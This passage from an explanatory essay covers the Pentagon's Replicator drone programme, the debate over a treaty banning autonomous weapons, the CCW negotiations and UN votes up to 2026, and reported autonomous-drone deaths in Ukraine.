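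By August 2024 the first units had finished training and were operating the systems in several regions, according to Defense Daily's *First Units Using Initial Replicator Systems Now, As Hicks Seeks Congress’ ‘Trust’* (2024). Hicks said then that the programme was on track to reach multiple thousands of systems by the end of August 2025, and she repeated this in January 2025, ten days before she left office. She had also said in summer 2024 that people used to ask "Can it work?" and now asked "Will it stick?", according to Air Force Times' *The Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ drone bonanza faces an uncertain future* (2025).

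The best available count suggests that Replicator was well behind its target late in the period. A former military official who left the Defense Innovation Unit in June 2025 said that the military had by then received "hundreds" of systems, with "thousands more" on contract. Deliveries would have had to rise several-fold to meet the target in the roughly two months left. Hicks and Sherman, who had left government by the deadline and rely on the public record, write that they "cannot say for sure" whether industry met it, and that it may have reached the goal since. This gap in the record is still striking for a programme whose main measure of success, Hicks said in November 2023, was whether the Pentagon would field thousands of systems on time.

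The initiative outlasted her tenure. Pete Hegseth, the new defense secretary, told Congress in June 2025 that it had made "enormous strides". The following month Congress provided $500 million for attritable autonomous systems, and Hicks and Sherman estimate that the same law put a total of $4 billion to $8 billion into expanding the kinds of capability Replicator had bought. In September The Wall Street Journal reported that Replicator's work had moved to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a new division under Special Operations Command, partly because of delays. Paparo, who commands American forces in the Indo-Pacific, said in December that Replicator was "very much alive" and that his forces were exercising with it. According to a Breaking Defense headline that month, the new group was looking at bigger drones.

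In June 2026, Hicks and Sherman concluded that Replicator's core intent, approach and funding appeared to continue under Hegseth. If so, other people now have to keep Hicks's promise about human responsibility.

### Looking back in 2026

*Move Fast and Scale*, the history Hicks and Sherman published that month, is the fullest insider account of Replicator. It covers the fights over money, the meetings, the choice of name and the handling of the press. It offers future reformers five lessons, on goals, incentives, leadership, follow-through and communication.

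Hicks's account of Replicator does not discuss human judgment over the use of force. She comes closest in the conclusion, where she asks whether Replicator encouraged "responsible development and adoption" of autonomous systems but leaves the answer to later appraisals. This doesn't show that she neglected the subject in office. She was writing about how to make a bureaucracy buy things quickly, and officials had to clear the text before publication. But she doesn't explain how her team applied the directive to thousands of new systems, though she is the person best placed to do so.

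Hicks and Sherman reconsider their secrecy only where it concerned money. They accept that disclosing the total cost and the funding plan earlier might have prevented some of the criticism. They would keep the same secrecy about the weapons themselves, and they recommend that approach to others in the Pentagon.

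## The proposed ban and the American refusal

The Pentagon can rewrite Directive 3000.09 at any time, so the Stop Killer Robots campaign wants a treaty whose limits on autonomous weapons would not depend on who holds office in Washington. The Biden and Trump administrations both opposed the idea, though in different ways.

### What the campaign wants

"Ban" is shorthand for a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that nobody can meaningfully control. It would also require meaningful human control over all other autonomous weapons, including a way for someone to intervene. Stop Killer Robots, on the website that carries its *RevCon Press release Sat 21st*, summarizes its policy as a call for "new international law to ensure human control over force".

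The campaign's moral argument concerns dignity. In what campaigners call "digital dehumanisation", a sensor turns a person into data and a machine acts on the data, so nobody considers whether that particular person should die. This objection would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake, so good test results can't refute it. But it has little force for anyone who thinks the victim is no worse off for being killed by a machine.

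Other arguments depend more on how the weapons perform. The Stop Killer Robots campaign warns that they could reinforce racial bias. Its *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) quotes a UN resolution that lists an arms race, miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict among the dangers.

The accountability argument bears most directly on Hicks's promise that a human is always responsible. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, points out that international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack. A commander whose weapon kills unforeseeably after losing its communications link is therefore unlikely to be prosecuted. Castellanos-Jankiewicz proposes enforceable duties on states that field unpredictable weapons and liability for the companies that build them. These measures would give victims someone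 to pursue, though they would not put a person back in control of the weapon.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants much the same treaty as the campaign. The treaty would ban autonomous weapons whose behaviour users can't predict and those that directly target people, and restrict the others. In October 2023, the ICRC's president and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, jointly called for new law, and Guterres wanted a binding treaty by 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots (2023). The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), posted on its law and policy blog on 3 December, returned to the ban on weapons that target people.

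### How one state can block a treaty

Most negotiations have taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), an umbrella treaty with 128 member states, which add a protocol for each kind of weapon. A 1995 protocol bans blinding lasers, and supporters of a new treaty like the precedent because that ban came before any army had used the weapons.

A protocol binds only the states that join it, and 111 had joined the protocol on lasers by May 2026. The United States could in principle let others adopt a protocol on autonomous weapons and stay outside it. But CCW members decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a protocol for everyone. A government has some reason to object even to a treaty it would never sign, because its allies might join and then refuse to host the weapons or operate alongside them. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur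 Treaty Negotiations* (2024) accuses India, Israel, Russia and the United States of exploiting the consensus rule.

The talks began in May 2014. In 2019 the members, including Russia, endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles. One holds that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. Hicks's "full stop" assurance of 2023 went no further than this principle.

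In 2023 the members told a group of government experts to draw up "elements of an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding. By September 2026 more than 70 states considered the draft a good enough basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The experts agreed on the text early that month, and Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called it a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

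The fullest summary of that text is in 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report that draws on the official documents. The text calls for a responsible human chain of command, suitable limits on target types, duration and area, and a way to switch the weapon off where feasible. It also calls for precautions against biased data and operators who trust the machine too readily. Most of this is similar to the Pentagon's directive. The ICRC complained that the experts had restated general principles of law and agreed on no prohibitions.

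### The conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November, shortly before Guterres's deadline for a treaty. In *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said Russia blocked the opening session over the European Union's right to speak. Delegates never adopted an agenda and talked informally all week.

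They had three proposals for the next round of work, which 日本時事新聞 sets beside the final decision:

| | Product | Deadline | Expert meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
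| Decision | Instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

Halfway through the week, the campaign counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how little influence that majority had. By Thursday evening, every operative part of the protocol proposal was in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still called for the experts to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had been replaced with "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had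 been removed.

Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and the meeting was closed, so his account calls for some caution. The Japanese report confirms the result but notes that the final document does not identify who objected. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, also blames Russia for weakening the outcome, and lists the United States and Israel with Russia as opponents of binding rules. Løvold accuses both Moscow and Washington in his headline, but the objections he reports from the last hours are all Russian. It is unclear whether the United States would have accepted the two o'clock text, since it did not need to reveal its answer while Russia was refusing.

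The experts now have until 2028 to draft an instrument on how the law of war applies to these weapons and how states should carry it out, and to recommend whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this "a significant step forward" (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, called it "pushing the can down the road for two more years" (Associated Press, 2026, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*).

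The Swiss have a point, since the experts' earlier task was only to list elements. But the group must also adopt its recommendation by consensus, so any member can still block a binding text. Rauf thought the states that most wanted a treaty were increasingly prepared to negotiate one elsewhere if the CCW stayed deadlocked. States had done this for cluster munitions through the "Oslo Process", which produced a ban in 2008 that the United States never joined.

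### The votes in New York

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no state can block a resolution there. Its resolutions on autonomous weapons are not binding, but they make each government take a public position every year. These are the votes in its First Committee, which handles disarmament:

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | For |
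| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | For |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against |

The full Assembly confirmed the first two resolutions with 152 and 166 votes in favour, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. In 2025 it voted 164 to 6, with China among the 7 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the six opponents as the United States, Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia.

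The American switch came with a change of president, but the resolutions had also become more demanding. The 2023 resolution mostly expressed concern, while the 2025 text asked CCW members to finish their draft "with a view to future negotiations". The 2026 text urged them to start negotiating, and a Biden administration might have resisted that too.

American votes on a separate resolution on military AI suggest that the new administration mattered more. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States voted for the resolution in 2024 and against a similar version in 2025. The American delegation said the text risked leading to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The delegation was objecting to international oversight itself, which goes well beyond preferring voluntary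 rules.

### Voluntary rules instead of a treaty

Biden's officials preferred voluntary rules. In December 2021 they proposed a non-binding code of conduct in Geneva, and in February 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Vergun lists the declaration's ten measures in *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*. They include conducting legal reviews, having senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, training personnel, testing systems throughout their lives, and being able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. None of the ten prohibits any weapon or requires a person to approve a strike.

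Forty-seven states had endorsed the declaration by November 2023. Hicks announced in October 2024 that the number had reached almost 60, and added, "I can't overstate the importance of this work," according to the Department of Defense. Her praise for these voluntary rules does not show that she rejected a treaty, and the Pentagon's account of her speech does not mention one. Her opposition to a ban is inferred from the policy she signed and the position of the government she served.

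That government based its case partly on the law of war, which already requires commanders to distinguish civilians from combatants and to take precautions, whatever weapon they use. The Trump administration made the same argument in a working paper of 4 November 2026, saying that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Castellanos-Jankiewicz replies that this law assumes that a person decides on each attack separately, whereas a swarm's attacks result from interactions among many sensors and machines. He is more persuasive about punishment than about legality, because sending an unpredictable weapon into a town is already unlawful, but proving what its commander intended may be impossible.

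American officials also argue that autonomy can spare civilians. A munition that recognises a radar can destroy it with less explosive than a salvo aimed at the whole hillside would use. The campaign's treaty could still allow such a weapon, because it would regulate autonomous attacks on objects rather than prohibit them. The precision argument is therefore an objection to a total ban, which neither the campaign nor the ICRC is seeking. The argument also relies on test results that the Pentagon doesn't publish.

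The hardest objection for treaty supporters is that rivals may not comply. 日本時事新聞 makes this case for Japan, arguing that if China, North Korea, Russia and the United States all stay out, a protocol would bind Japan and leave its neighbours' weapons untouched. Supporters can answer that Russia and China have not endorsed the Political Declaration either, and that the Pentagon accepts the limits in its own directive without asking China to match them. But the Pentagon can loosen those limits if a war goes badly. Campaigners want a treaty because it would remove that freedom, and for the same reason a military planner might not want one.

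The working paper also argued that a voluntary text is faster, because states can apply it at once, without waiting for ratification, and revise it as technology changes. The declaration supports this, having gained almost 60 endorsements in 20 months. But the American timetable in Geneva weakens the argument, even allowing for the time a treaty takes to ratify. The United States wanted until the end of 2029 for a first version of its voluntary text, while the seven treaty sponsors wanted a draft protocol in 2027.

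### The radar drone under the proposed treaty

The radar-hunting drone would easily meet some of the treaty's requirements. It targets objects, though people may be standing beside them. Its users limit the target type, the area and the time, as the experts' text of September 2026 recommends. If tests show that it reliably recognises radars, its users can also predict roughly what it will do.

The difficulty is intervention, because nobody can call the drone off once the enemy jams the link. The experts' text requires a means of deactivation only where feasible, so the drone would probably satisfy it. A strict treaty might require the drone to abandon its mission when it loses contact, which would make it of little use against an enemy who can jam the link. A looser treaty might allow a shorter flight over an area the commander knows is empty of civilians. The campaign and the Pentagon could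 conceivably agree on the looser treaty.

If the Air Force reprogrammed the same drone to hunt people, they could not agree. The campaign's treaty would prohibit it, no matter how small the area or how good the software. The directive would require the same two senior reviews as for the radar version, and the reviewers could approve it.

Drones that target people would have to make much harder distinctions than weapons that target radars, which don't surrender and rarely resemble anything a civilian carries. The law of war protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and a drone would have to recognise both. It would also have to tell a rifle from a shovel.

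A defender of the weapon could point to a stretch of trench that civilians left months ago. Artillery already kills people there whom no gunner has seen, and a drone that attacked only armed men might spare a medic whom a shell would have killed. The campaign has to answer with an argument from dignity, that the drone chooses a person to attack whereas the gunner chose only a place. Anyone who finds that difference decisive will want the ban even if the drone kills fewer people by mistake, but others will want to see the error rates.

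### Deaths in Ukraine

Autonomous drones have reportedly carried out both kinds of killing in Ukraine. Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes a 2024 attack near Bakhmut in which a swarm of ten drones killed at least two combatants, probably the first people to die this way. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said AI had identified the targets. He said, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead" in the chosen area.

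This account should be treated with caution because it relies on a manufacturer, who has a reason to advertise what such drones can do. If it is accurate, the swarm did what the campaign most wants to prohibit. An opponent of the ban could reply that the dead were soldiers on a battlefield and that a person had chosen the area. But Kokhanovskyy's boast also suggests a lack of precision, since a weapon that kills everything in an area does not distinguish between the people in it.

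The second case is better supported. In July 2026 a Russian drone guided by experimental AI killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Forensic analysis showed that it had no link to an operator and steered itself with a commercial Nvidia chip. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near people sheltering. It is fairly clear what the drone struck and whom it killed, but physical evidence is less able to show how its software reached its decisions.

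Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that the case exposes the accountability gap, because the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". They did, but the drone seems to have killed these people by flying into a building, not by mistaking them for fuel tanks, and an older guided missile can fail in the same way. A defender of the American position could call this a failure of testing and precautions, which the law of war and Directive 3000.09 already address, and could add that Russia might have ignored a treaty anyway.

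A ban on weapons that target people would not have covered this drone, because it was targeting tanks. But the campaign's treaty would also require human control over weapons outside the ban. Under a strict version of that requirement, the operators would have had to leave the drone on the ground unless they had a working link and someone able to turn it away from the building.
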